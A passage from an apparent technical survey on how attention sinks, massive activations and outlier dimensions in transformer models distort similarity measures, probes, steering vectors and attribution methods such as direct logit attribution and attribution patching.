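In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 triggers the massive activations. For this coordinate, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$, and that column's largest entries are at the massive coordinates. Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors with the largest value moved to coordinate 894, and this produced massive activations. Moving the value to either of two other coordinates did not. They found such a gating coordinate in all six models, although in some of them two or three columns contribute rather than one.

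Mao and colleagues also changed coordinate 894 of the first token while LLaMA-3.2-1B processed ordinary sentences. At the coordinate's usual value of 8.8, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Its share stayed near 89% when the value was lowered to -2.5, but was about 46% at -7.5 or below. The massive activations disappeared at strongly negative values. Ordinary tokens have values around zero at this coordinate and don't become sinks, so something else about the first token must help make it one. Mao and colleagues don't explain why a particular coordinate takes on this role during training.

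### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of their 7-billion-parameter model to find out whether sinks depend on this process. The table shows a selection.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| A single linear layer in place of each MLP | 12.5 | 59% | 688 |
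| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, but with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| A squashing function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| No loss on the first 1,023 positions | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

Normalizing a layer's output, which limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream, reduced the massive activations but hardly affected the sinks. The squashing function works on each coordinate separately, so one large value cannot shrink the rest, yet the model that used it had more sinks than the original. Leaving the early positions out of the loss led to far fewer sinks but made activations ten times as large. The quadratic amplifier isn't essential either, because the linear variant shows that large values can build up gradually over many layers.

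If sinks can form in several ways, that would help explain why setting massive activations to zero ruins LLaMA-3.2-1B but barely affects GPT-2. The variants may also explain why Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, which normalizes its queries and keys, as well as the outputs of its layers instead of their inputs. Gemma 3 is harder to explain because it also normalizes its layers' outputs but still has extreme activations. The learned constants in its output normalization might scale a few coordinates back up.

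### Why outliers fall on single coordinates

The amplifier explains how an MLP produces a large value, but not why single coordinates stand out. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through full matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model in different coordinates. Nothing in this design favours any coordinate, so a large direction should be spread over all of them.

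Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated this puzzle in a model with 200 million parameters. Of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 exceeded a size of 6 on at least one token of their test texts. To measure the effect without a threshold, they calculated the kurtosis of each vector's coordinates $x_i$,

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x_i - \mu)^4]}{\mathbb{E}[(x_i - \mu)^2]^2}.$$

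A randomly rotated vector has a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. A few very large coordinates make the kurtosis much higher. In their model, it was far above 3.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether LayerNorm causes the outliers, since it has separate constants for each coordinate and subtracts the coordinates' mean. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one constant for the whole vector, and the model performed just as well and still had outliers. They also tested whether numerical precision was the cause, since computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by less than training from a different random start did, which is evidence against this explanation.

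Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers vanished from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers used. When every layer had its own rotation, only slight traces of the outliers remained. Both models performed as well as the original. Outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates, and the model doesn't need these outliers to perform well. The most likely remaining cause was the Adam optimizer, though they considered this unproven.

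For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square. It then changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If one rotates the axes so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam steps exactly in the gradient's direction. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps in proportion to the gradient, takes the same path in any rotated coordinates.

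Kaul and colleagues tested the optimizers in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, using softmax-1 and normalization with a single constant. Adam produced a kurtosis of 140, compared with 5.0 for SGD with momentum and 3.2 for plain SGD. SGD needed eight times as much training, but with momentum it reached a slightly better perplexity than Adam, so poor training can't explain its low kurtosis.

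They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam and rotates the result back. It reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 with almost the same perplexity as Adam. When they restored the usual RMSNorm, with one constant per coordinate, the kurtosis rose to 381 even under OrthoAdam, so normalization can cause outliers too. Elhage and colleagues could not have seen this because they removed the separate constants but kept Adam, which is enough to cause outliers.

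Kaul and colleagues conclude that outliers and first-token sinks are unrelated and need separate solutions, but their measurements only partly support this. The table gives the average kurtosis for the first token, then for all other tokens.

| Model | Softmax, Adam | Softmax-1, Adam | Softmax, OrthoAdam | Softmax-1, OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60M | 314 / 78 | 106 / 81 | 261 / 11 | 8 / 7 |
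| Llama 2 style, 130M | 435 / 170 | 208 / 181 | 436 / 170 | 4 / 7 |

In the GPT-2-style model, softmax-1 mainly helps with the first token and OrthoAdam with the others. This suggests that massive activations and outlier dimensions have partly separate causes. But in the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam has no effect without softmax-1.

A single direction can also dominate when kurtosis is low. If a rotation spread the value of 3,000 from the earlier example evenly over all 768 coordinates, each would be about 108. No coordinate would stand out, but normalization would shrink everything else just as much. Rotation doesn't change an SAE's FVU either, so a model without outlier dimensions could still have a PC1 that makes the score look better than it should.

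Puccetti and colleagues found that outlier dimensions in BERT track word frequency, which fits this account. Frequency may explain what information a dominant direction carries, and the optimizer may explain why that direction lies along a single coordinate.

### Architectures that avoid the structure

If sinks serve to switch heads off, they shouldn't form in a model that has a dedicated switch. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by adding gates, which multiply a head's output by a number computed from the current token's vector. With one gate per head, only 6% of heads had sinks and the largest activation was 186, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Gates that ignored the input and gates that depended only on position each left 41% of heads with sinks. A single gate for all heads left 31%. Sinks therefore mostly disappear only when each head can switch itself off in response to the context,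 which strongly supports the no-op account.

Softmax-1 gives each head a simpler alternative to the sink. A more flexible version replaces the 1 in the denominator with a constant learned for each head, often called a sink logit. But removing the need for a sink token does not remove all large activations. In Kaul and colleagues' 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, softmax-1 reduced the largest activation on the first token, averaged over layers, from about 7,000 to 1,100, while the largest on other tokens stayed around 1,000.

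Some open models now include these changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) have learned sink logits, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) has gated attention. These models may show fewer sinks than Llama, but their heads can still switch off, using the extra term in the softmax or the gate instead of attending to the first token.

### What a testbed would need

Attention sinks need softmax attention and a task on which heads are sometimes not needed. A causal mask makes sinks likely to form at the first token. Tracr meets these conditions, which is why it has a hand-built fallback to BOS. Massive activations also seem to require layers that can add large values to the residual stream and, in most cases, normalization that turns those values into a stable signal. Outlier dimensions require something that treats coordinates differently, such as Adam or separate normalization constants.

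Meeting these conditions may not be enough to produce sinks. InterpBench's largest model has 64 coordinates and four heads per layer. If the heads divide these equally, each has 16, and only 10% of heads of that size had sinks in the 7-billion-parameter experiments. That figure comes from language modelling, however. Ran-Milo's much smaller models developed strong sinks on a task designed to require them, so the task may matter more than the size of the network.

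Most of these training experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and the disagreement over context length shows that their results may not hold at larger scales. A testbed could still start from a small model trained on ordinary text, since Gu and colleagues' models developed sinks after one to two billion tokens. Its builders would then have to add a known circuit without destroying the structure that training produced.

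## Tests on probes and similarity measures

Take two vectors of 768 coordinates, such as the residual-stream vectors of two tokens in GPT-2 small. Both have the value 100 at one coordinate. At the other 767 coordinates their values have a size of about 1 and are unrelated. The unrelated products mostly cancel in the dot product, so the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 767} \approx 0.93.$$

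The two tokens' vectors agree on only one coordinate, but a researcher would usually take such a high cosine to mean that the model represents the tokens similarly. The other 767 coordinates can only move the cosine between 0.86, if they are exact opposites, and 1, if they are identical.

A large constant coordinate raises the cosine of every pair of vectors by nearly the same amount, which leaves their ranking intact. If the coordinate varies, it can change the ranking. Two unrelated vectors whose large coordinate is 90 have a cosine of 0.914, and two whose large coordinate is 110 have a cosine of 0.940. This gap is about ten times the typical spread from chance agreement among the other 767 coordinates, so the ranking would mostly reflect the large coordinate.

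### Cosine similarity in trained models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for this effect in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet (a model that learns to predict words in varying orders). They ran the models on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens. The cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is a sum in which coordinate $i$ contributes

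$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

so they could calculate each coordinate's share of the average cosine.

To test whether the large coordinates also account for differences in cosine similarity between pairs, they deleted the top contributors, recomputed the cosines and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation gives the share of the original variation that the remaining coordinates explain. The table shows selected layers, along with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

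| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.49 | 35% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 3% | 2% |
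| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 99% | 95% |

One coordinate almost entirely determines the similarity measure in the late layers of BERT and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, that coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. In GPT-2's last layer, the measure depends on three coordinates. GPT-2's middle layers are less affected.

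Euclidean distance fares worse than cosine in GPT-2's middle layers. After the three coordinates with the most variance are deleted, the remaining coordinates explain only 9% of the variation in distance at layer 6 and 0.2% at layer 9. First tokens are probably the cause. The texts were 128 tokens long, so about one random pair in 64 contains exactly one first token, and a massive activation in that token would put it very far from the other. Some of the published correlations look like copying errors, because the results for deleting five coordinates repeat those for deleting three in every transformer layer. This makes the exact percentages less reliable, but the shares of the average cosine come from a separate calculation.

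Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether these coordinates affect the models' predictions as much as they affect cosine similarity, in which case cosine would still be a fair summary of what the models use. They set single coordinates to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, deleting the dominant coordinates made almost no difference. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and dominant coordinates often mattered more than ordinary ones, but their effect on predictions was still out of proportion to their effect on cosine. Puccetti and colleagues found severe damage in BERT, but they disabled the outliers in all 12 layers at once, so the two results don't conflict.

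The dominant coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two different texts have an average cosine similarity above 0.99. The average among all other tokens is still 0.62, so leaving out first tokens would not solve the problem.

### What standardization changes

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred remedy is to standardize each coordinate:

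$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over a body of text. Every coordinate then varies by the same amount. To test whether this makes the cosine more meaningful, they used 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over at least 200 sentences and correlated the cosines with the ratings.

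Standardization improved the correlation in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean was enough in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary a lot between tokens. Deleting the top seven principal components also usually helped, but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

Correcting for outlier dimensions overturned some published conclusions. In earlier studies, similarity in these models' last layers hardly matched human ratings, which suggested that late layers lose word meaning. After standardization, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers did. Ethayarajh had reported in 2019 that two uses of the same word in GPT-2's late layers were hardly more similar than two random words. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted five coordinates, uses of the same word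 were clearly more similar than random words. These experiments changed only the similarity measure, so they show that outlier dimensions caused the errors.

Standardization adjusts coordinates one by one, so it would miss a dominant direction that spreads evenly over many of them. The result also depends on which tokens the researcher uses to calculate $\sigma_i$. Suppose a coordinate is 3,000 on the first of every 128 tokens and varies by about 1 on the others. Its standard deviation is then about 264, and standardization shrinks the variation on ordinary tokens to 0.004. Calculating $\sigma_i$ without the first tokens avoids this.

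### Comparing whole layers

Researchers often compare layers or models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through both, collect the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, subtract each column's mean and compute

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale.

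CKA in effect squares each direction's share of the variance, which makes dominant directions count even more. Suppose the inputs have the same values along one direction in both layers, and this direction carries 70% of the variance. The other 30% is spread evenly over 100 directions that have nothing in common between the layers. Then

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 100 \times 0.003^2} \approx 0.998.$$

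Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, found signs of such dominance. They used CKA to compare each layer of several chat models with its neighbours, reading only the last token of each input, and measured how well the leading principal components carried over between the same layers. In LLaMA2-13B, CKA closely followed this measure for the top three components on all five datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.94. The same was true of the 7B model on four datasets, but on the fifth the correlation was only 0.41 with three components, rising to 0.79 with four.

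This evidence is only correlational, because it does not show what CKA would be without those components. The components may also play a useful role in the model. Liu and colleagues link them to how the model turns reasoning into a conclusion, and the layers that differed most from their neighbours tended to matter most in fine-tuning. An index that depends on three directions can still be useful if those directions are important to the model.

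Outliers are also smaller in some measurements. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate carries about 9% of the variance on average, and between 1% and 17% depending on the model. Delisle and Tan found a larger share for PC1, 70% or more, but PC1 can combine several coordinates. Even a shared direction with 9% of the variance would raise CKA to about 0.5 if the remaining variance were unrelated and spread over 100 directions, as in the example above.

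### Scale and the fitting of probes

A linear probe is less vulnerable to large coordinates than cosine similarity is, because the probe has a separate weight for each coordinate. If one coordinate becomes 100 times as large, dividing its weight by 100 gives the same score. Rescaling therefore can't change the lowest loss an unpenalized linear probe can reach or the predictions a fully fitted probe makes.

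This guarantee requires enough data to determine the best weights. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, many different weight vectors usually classify every training example correctly, and the one the optimizer finds can depend on scale.

A weight penalty also removes the guarantee. Probes often minimize classification loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, which keeps the weights small. A coordinate of size 100 needs a weight of 0.01 to change the score by 1, while a coordinate of size 1 needs a weight of 1, which incurs 10,000 times the penalty. The probe may therefore rely on a large coordinate that predicts the label poorly instead of a small one that predicts it well. This follows from the algebra, but how much it reduces accuracy on real activations remains to be measured.

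There is direct evidence that the scale of activations can stop a probe from converging. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, studied two versions of a one-billion-parameter Qwen model. Activations reached 17,536 in the ordinary version and 378 in the other, which has gates on its attention outputs that suppress massive activations. Changing a probe weight by 0.001 moves the probe's score by 17.5 if the weight multiplies a value of 17,536 and by 0.001 if it multiplies a value of 1, so no single step size suits both weights.

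Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the next token, first using raw activations, one pass through the data and a learning rate of 0.001. In layers 8 to 28 of the ordinary model, these probes did worse than a probe with all its weights at zero, which assigns every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Probes on the gated model did much better.

When Kim and colleagues standardized each coordinate, most of the gap between the models disappeared. Standardization doesn't change what a linear probe can express, so the ordinary model's activations must already have contained the missing information about the next token. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17 and vanished when they excluded the first position. Training for up to five passes at a lower learning rate largely closed it even with the first position included.

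Many probing studies should suffer less from this problem, because they have an easier task, such as separating two classes using one token per text, and use a solver that runs until the fit stops improving. There is also some evidence that the dominant direction makes little difference to probes. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training SAEs, the average accuracy of probes on the latents changed by less than one percentage point.

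### Averaging over tokens and shortcuts

Some probes use all the tokens of a text. The simplest design, a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), averages the scores of its $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

Averaging a linear probe's scores over tokens gives the same result as scoring the average activation. If the first token has a value of 3,000 at one coordinate and the others are close to zero there, the average is 60 in a text of 50 tokens and 15 in a text of 200. The average at that coordinate therefore depends on the length of the text. If the positive examples in a dataset tend to be shorter, the probe can separate them by length, and it will also do well on held-out examples from the same dataset.

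The experiments on averaging do not show that this happens in practice. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that probes with average pooling did poorly on a small model and suggests that they could not filter out uninformative tokens, but it doesn't test this explanation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to the last token of each text and then compared ways of scoring new texts. Averaging over a whole review, without special tokens, raised the AUC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Averaging therefore seems harmless when special tokens are excluded, but the comparison does not show the effect of including them.

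Probes on single tokens can also use position as a shortcut. If the false statements in a dataset usually come later in the text than the true ones, a probe could learn position instead of truth. Positional directions often have high variance, so a weight penalty would favor this shortcut. This argument is plausible, but a direct test would train the same probe on data where positions are matched between the classes and on data where they are not.

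In a sanity check in the SimpleStories experiments, probes on a network with random weights achieved about 40% of the relative accuracy of probes on the trained model, which was better than chance. A random network has learned nothing, so the probes must have exploited regularities in the input, though not necessarily position.

Reading only the last token avoids the first position but not necessarily massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur on the first full stop, which is often the last token of a one-sentence statement. If the statement mentions "St. Petersburg", the full stop in "St." comes earlier and could carry the massive activation instead. An abbreviation could therefore make the last-token activations of two statements very different. This follows from where Sun and colleagues found massive activations, but its effect on probes is untested.

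### Outlier dimensions that carry the label

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, give a reason not to dismiss outlier dimensions as noise and delete them. They fine-tuned eight models on five language tasks with two possible answers each. In each fine-tuned model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance across sentence vectors and classified sentences by whether its value was above or below a threshold.

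Using this coordinate alone gave an average accuracy of 79.7% in GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On movie-review sentiment, accuracy was 91.7% with the coordinate and 91.8% with the full model. Average accuracy fell by about five points in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, but from 83.6% to 69.4% in BERT and from 88.2% to 71.2% in RoBERTa. Results sometimes also differed between tasks within a model. Pythia-410M lost no accuracy on deciding whether a sentence answers a question, but on deciding whether one sentence follows from another it fell from 71.9% to 47.7%, no better than guessing.

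Even in BERT, other outlier dimensions could encode the label. On the question-answering task, the dimension with the fifth-highest variance came within 1% of the full model's accuracy on its own. Dimensions with higher variance tended to classify better.

Fine-tuning may have put the label information in the outlier dimensions. The top three outlier dimensions in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that they carried that information beforehand. The experiment also doesn't show that deleting the top dimension would reduce accuracy, because several others could carry the same information.

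These results are compatible with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who deleted coordinates from models without task-specific fine-tuning and measured general word prediction. A coordinate can matter little for word prediction and still encode information needed for a task the model learns later. Deletion can also disturb the model. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with an attention pattern in which many tokens attend to the same special tokens. Standardizing a copy of the activations leaves the model unchanged and still lets a probe use the outlier dimensions if they help.

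### Mean-difference directions and steering vectors

Researchers often find a direction for a concept by subtracting averages instead of fitting a probe. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p),$$

where $D_+$ contains texts that show the concept, $D_-$ contains texts that don't, and $a(p)$ is the activation for text $p$. Adding a multiple of $u$ to the model's activations as it runs, which is called steering, should make the concept more or less prominent in the output.

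A massive activation with the same value in both sets of texts cancels in the subtraction, but if the researcher averages over all tokens, it cancels only when the texts are equally long. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557. With 50 tokens per text in one set and 60 in the other, it adds 51 to one average and 43 to the other, a difference of 8.5 at that coordinate. Sun and colleagues measured a median value of 0.2 in one layer, so the difference caused by text length could easily exceed the difference caused by the concept.

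Such an error would also affect steering. If a researcher multiplies this direction by ten and adds it to an ordinary token, the massive coordinate grows by 85. If the token's other values are typically about 0.3 in size, the next RMSNorm would leave them roughly a fifth as large as they would be without steering. The output could change considerably for reasons unrelated to the concept.

When matched texts are unavailable, researchers often subtract the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the concept's examples, which removes offsets that all activations share. But if the dataset includes first tokens and the concept's examples all come from the middle of texts, the massive activation appears only in the dataset average, so it remains in the difference.

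Common practice avoids most of these problems. Contrastive Activation Addition uses only the last token's activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the method as taking the mean difference over many pairs of prompts. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) notes that most studies also use only the last token, although they usually add the vector at every input position. Last-token activations still contain outlier dimensions, but a coordinate that is large and nearly constant cancels in the difference.

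Some newer methods are more vulnerable to dominant coordinates. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) collects activations from individual tokens, pairs each positive activation with the nearest negative one by cosine distance, and subtracts within each pair. The pairing is meant to match tokens so that only the difference in context remains. If a few coordinates dominate the cosine, as in Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, the method could pair tokens by position or punctuation instead.

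None of these concerns has been shown to make steering fail. There seems to be no published test comparing how a steering vector affects the model's output when it is computed with and without the first token. Such a test would take little compute, since both vectors could come from the same recorded activations.

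## Tests on attribution: normalization and saturated attention

Probes and similarity measures depend only on the recorded activations. An attribution score also depends on what the network does between a component and the output, including normalization and softmax. Both are nonlinear, so either can make an otherwise exact score approximate. In the tests so far, normalization causes large errors in direct logit attribution but apparently few of those in attribution patching, although researchers have often blamed it for attribution errors.

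### What a frozen divisor hides

Let $x$ be the final residual-stream vector, $f$ the output of one component and $u$ the unembedding vector of a token. Without normalization, the token's logit is $x \cdot u$, and deleting a component lowers it by exactly $f \cdot u$. With normalization, once the centring and learned constants are folded into the unembedding, the logit is $x \cdot u / \sigma(x)$. Deleting the component now changes the divisor too, so the direct effect is

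$$\frac{x \cdot u}{\sigma(x)} - \frac{(x-f)\cdot u}{\sigma(x-f)} = \frac{f \cdot u}{\sigma(x)} + (x-f)\cdot u\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(x)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(x-f)}\right).$$

Direct logit attribution freezes the divisor at $\sigma(x)$ and keeps only the first term on the right. The second term multiplies the change in the divisor by the combined contribution of all the other components, so even a tiny change can matter.

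Suppose a token has a logit of 10, and the frozen calculation attributes 0.1 of it to one head. The head's output accounts for 2% of the squared length of $x$ and is perpendicular to the rest of $x$. Deleting that output shrinks the divisor by 1%, which raises the other components' contribution from 9.9 to 10.0. The logit stays at 10, so the head's direct effect is about zero instead of 0.1.

The error is much smaller for a small difference between two tokens' logits. If the difference is 1 and the head contributes 0.1 of it, deleting the head leaves 0.9, which normalization then scales up to 0.909. The direct effect is therefore 0.091, and the frozen score of 0.1 is only 10% too high.

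Freezing also hides components that act only through the divisor, such as the latents that regulate the entropy of Gemma 2 2B's output.

The growth of the other contributions can look like self-repair, in which later components compensate for a deleted one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirms that LayerNorm can cause this effect even when no later component changes its output. The paper measures self-repair after deleting a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Attention and MLP read the same input in each Pythia layer, so the last MLP never receives this head's output, and only the final LayerNorm can compensate for the deletion.

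For each head, the paper takes the 2% of tokens on which the head has the largest direct effect and measures how much of the self-repair comes from LayerNorm, later heads and MLPs. It warns against expressing self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect, because the data are noisy and the fraction often takes extreme values. Since LayerNorm can account for some of the repair, a researcher who finds that deleting a head does little damage should check the LayerNorm divisor before looking for backup heads.

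### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

In 2024, Heimersheim developed the method for removing LayerNorm, using GPT-2 small. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025).

The method replaces the standard deviation of each token's vector with a constant, the average over all tokens in a batch, which makes the layer linear. It changes one normalization step at a time and trains the model between changes, because the loss usually jumps after each one. It starts with the steps before the MLPs, then changes those before the queries and keys, then those before the values, and finally the one before the unembedding.

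The first token causes difficulties because its vector is so long. Heimersheim gave the first position and end-of-text tokens their own constant and removed these exceptions at the end. Baroni and colleagues instead added a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a token's vector before the final normalization and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over ordinary tokens. The penalty pushes all positions towards the same scale. An earlier version without it worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models.

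The table gives the loss on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The researchers left out sequences with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data. As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorm intact.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
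| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raises GPT-2 XL's loss by 0.03 nats, which increases its perplexity by about 2.6%. In GPT-2 large, most of the increase comes from the fine-tuning itself, because the fine-tuned control has almost as high a loss. Further training did not close the gap between the models with and without LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without LayerNorm has an average loss of 130 because it is extremely overconfident on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original.

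### The error of direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens to compare each head's frozen score with its true direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute error by the average size of the direct effect. The resulting relative error was 49% in the original GPT-2 small (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the control, and zero in the model without LayerNorm.

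The 49% figure is evidence of how well the method works on ordinary models, but the zero is not, because it follows from the algebra. The 49% may not apply to other measures, though. It was measured on a single token's logit, whereas many circuit studies use the difference between two tokens' logits, in which the other components' contributions partly cancel. It is also an average that can depend heavily on a few heads.

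Heimersheim had argued that freezing the divisor probably doesn't obscure important behaviour, since GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm. The 49% error is a reason to doubt that conclusion for direct logit attribution. A model that can adapt to a constant divisor may still have used a varying one beforehand, and researchers usually want to explain the original model.

### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

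There was also good reason to expect LayerNorm to cause errors in attribution patching. Suppose a logit measures the residual vector's component along the direction in which the vector already points. With normalization, the logit depends only on the vector's direction and is already at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. Replacing the vector with a perpendicular one would reduce the logit to zero, but attribution patching would predict no change, whereas without normalization its prediction would be exact.

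Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts on which the model has to choose between two names. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching was known to do badly. The estimates were about equally wrong in GPT-2 small, the control and the model without LayerNorm. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and subtracted the total without LayerNorm from the control's total. The difference averaged -0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing LayerNorm did not help.

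They conclude that other nonlinearities are probably responsible. This is the most natural reading, but the fine-tuning also changed the model. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads with an attention sink fell from 55% to 45%. Three neurons that had regulated the model's confidence no longer affected its loss, and the entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53.

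The control accounts for the extra training, but not for other changes in the model as it adapted to losing LayerNorm. Its attention layers and MLPs now receive inputs whose scale can vary, which might make the softmax or the MLPs harder to approximate. LayerNorm could therefore have caused errors in the original model, with other components causing similar errors in the new one. The pattern of errors across layers is similar in the two models, which makes such a close substitution less likely but doesn't rule it out.

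In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copied the final residual vector from one prompt's run into another's in fourteen unaltered models with up to 32 billion parameters. Only the last normalization and the unembedding follow this point, plus a cap on the logits in Gemma 2. A linear estimate of the effect, with the gradient taken halfway between the two vectors, was off by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. Taking the gradient at the starting vector, as attribution patching does, roughly doubled the error in most tasks.

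So the last normalization layer adds little error to the average estimate of a difference between two logits. Errors on single prompts could be larger, since most tasks used each pair of prompts in both directions, which cancels part of the error in the average. The result also doesn't cover the dozens of earlier normalization layers. Still, both studies suggest that LayerNorm is not the main source of error in attribution patching.

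### When an attention weight is close to zero

Softmax is the obvious other suspect. Consider a head that gives one token a weight of 0.005 and nearly all the rest to a sink. If the token's score rises by $\Delta$ and the other scores stay the same, its weight $a$ becomes

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{\Delta}}.$$

For $\Delta = 5$ the new weight is 0.43. The gradient of the weight with respect to the score is $a(1-a) = 0.004975$, so the linear estimate of the rise is 0.025. The true rise is 17 times as large.

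In the opposite direction, the estimate is too large. If the token starts with a weight of 0.43 and its score falls by 5, the gradient predicts a loss of 1.22, almost three times that weight. The result of attribution patching can therefore depend on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

Saturated attention weights must be common in trained models, because most heads in the Llama models put a large share of their attention on the first token. These heads are idle on most tokens, and a gradient taken on those tokens gives little indication of what a head would do on the tokens it responds to.

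### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for the components that attribution patching misses. They treat attribution patching as a filter that estimates the effect of every component, after which a researcher patches the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This exposes any component that the estimate ranked too high, but one it ranked too low may never be tested. Testing every component is infeasible, since a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

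The tests compared attribution estimates with real patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. Many of the components whose effects were badly underestimated were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot, as we would expect if saturation caused the errors.

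Their correction runs the softmax again with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from there on. For a query at position $i$, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta m \approx \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_{ij}},$$

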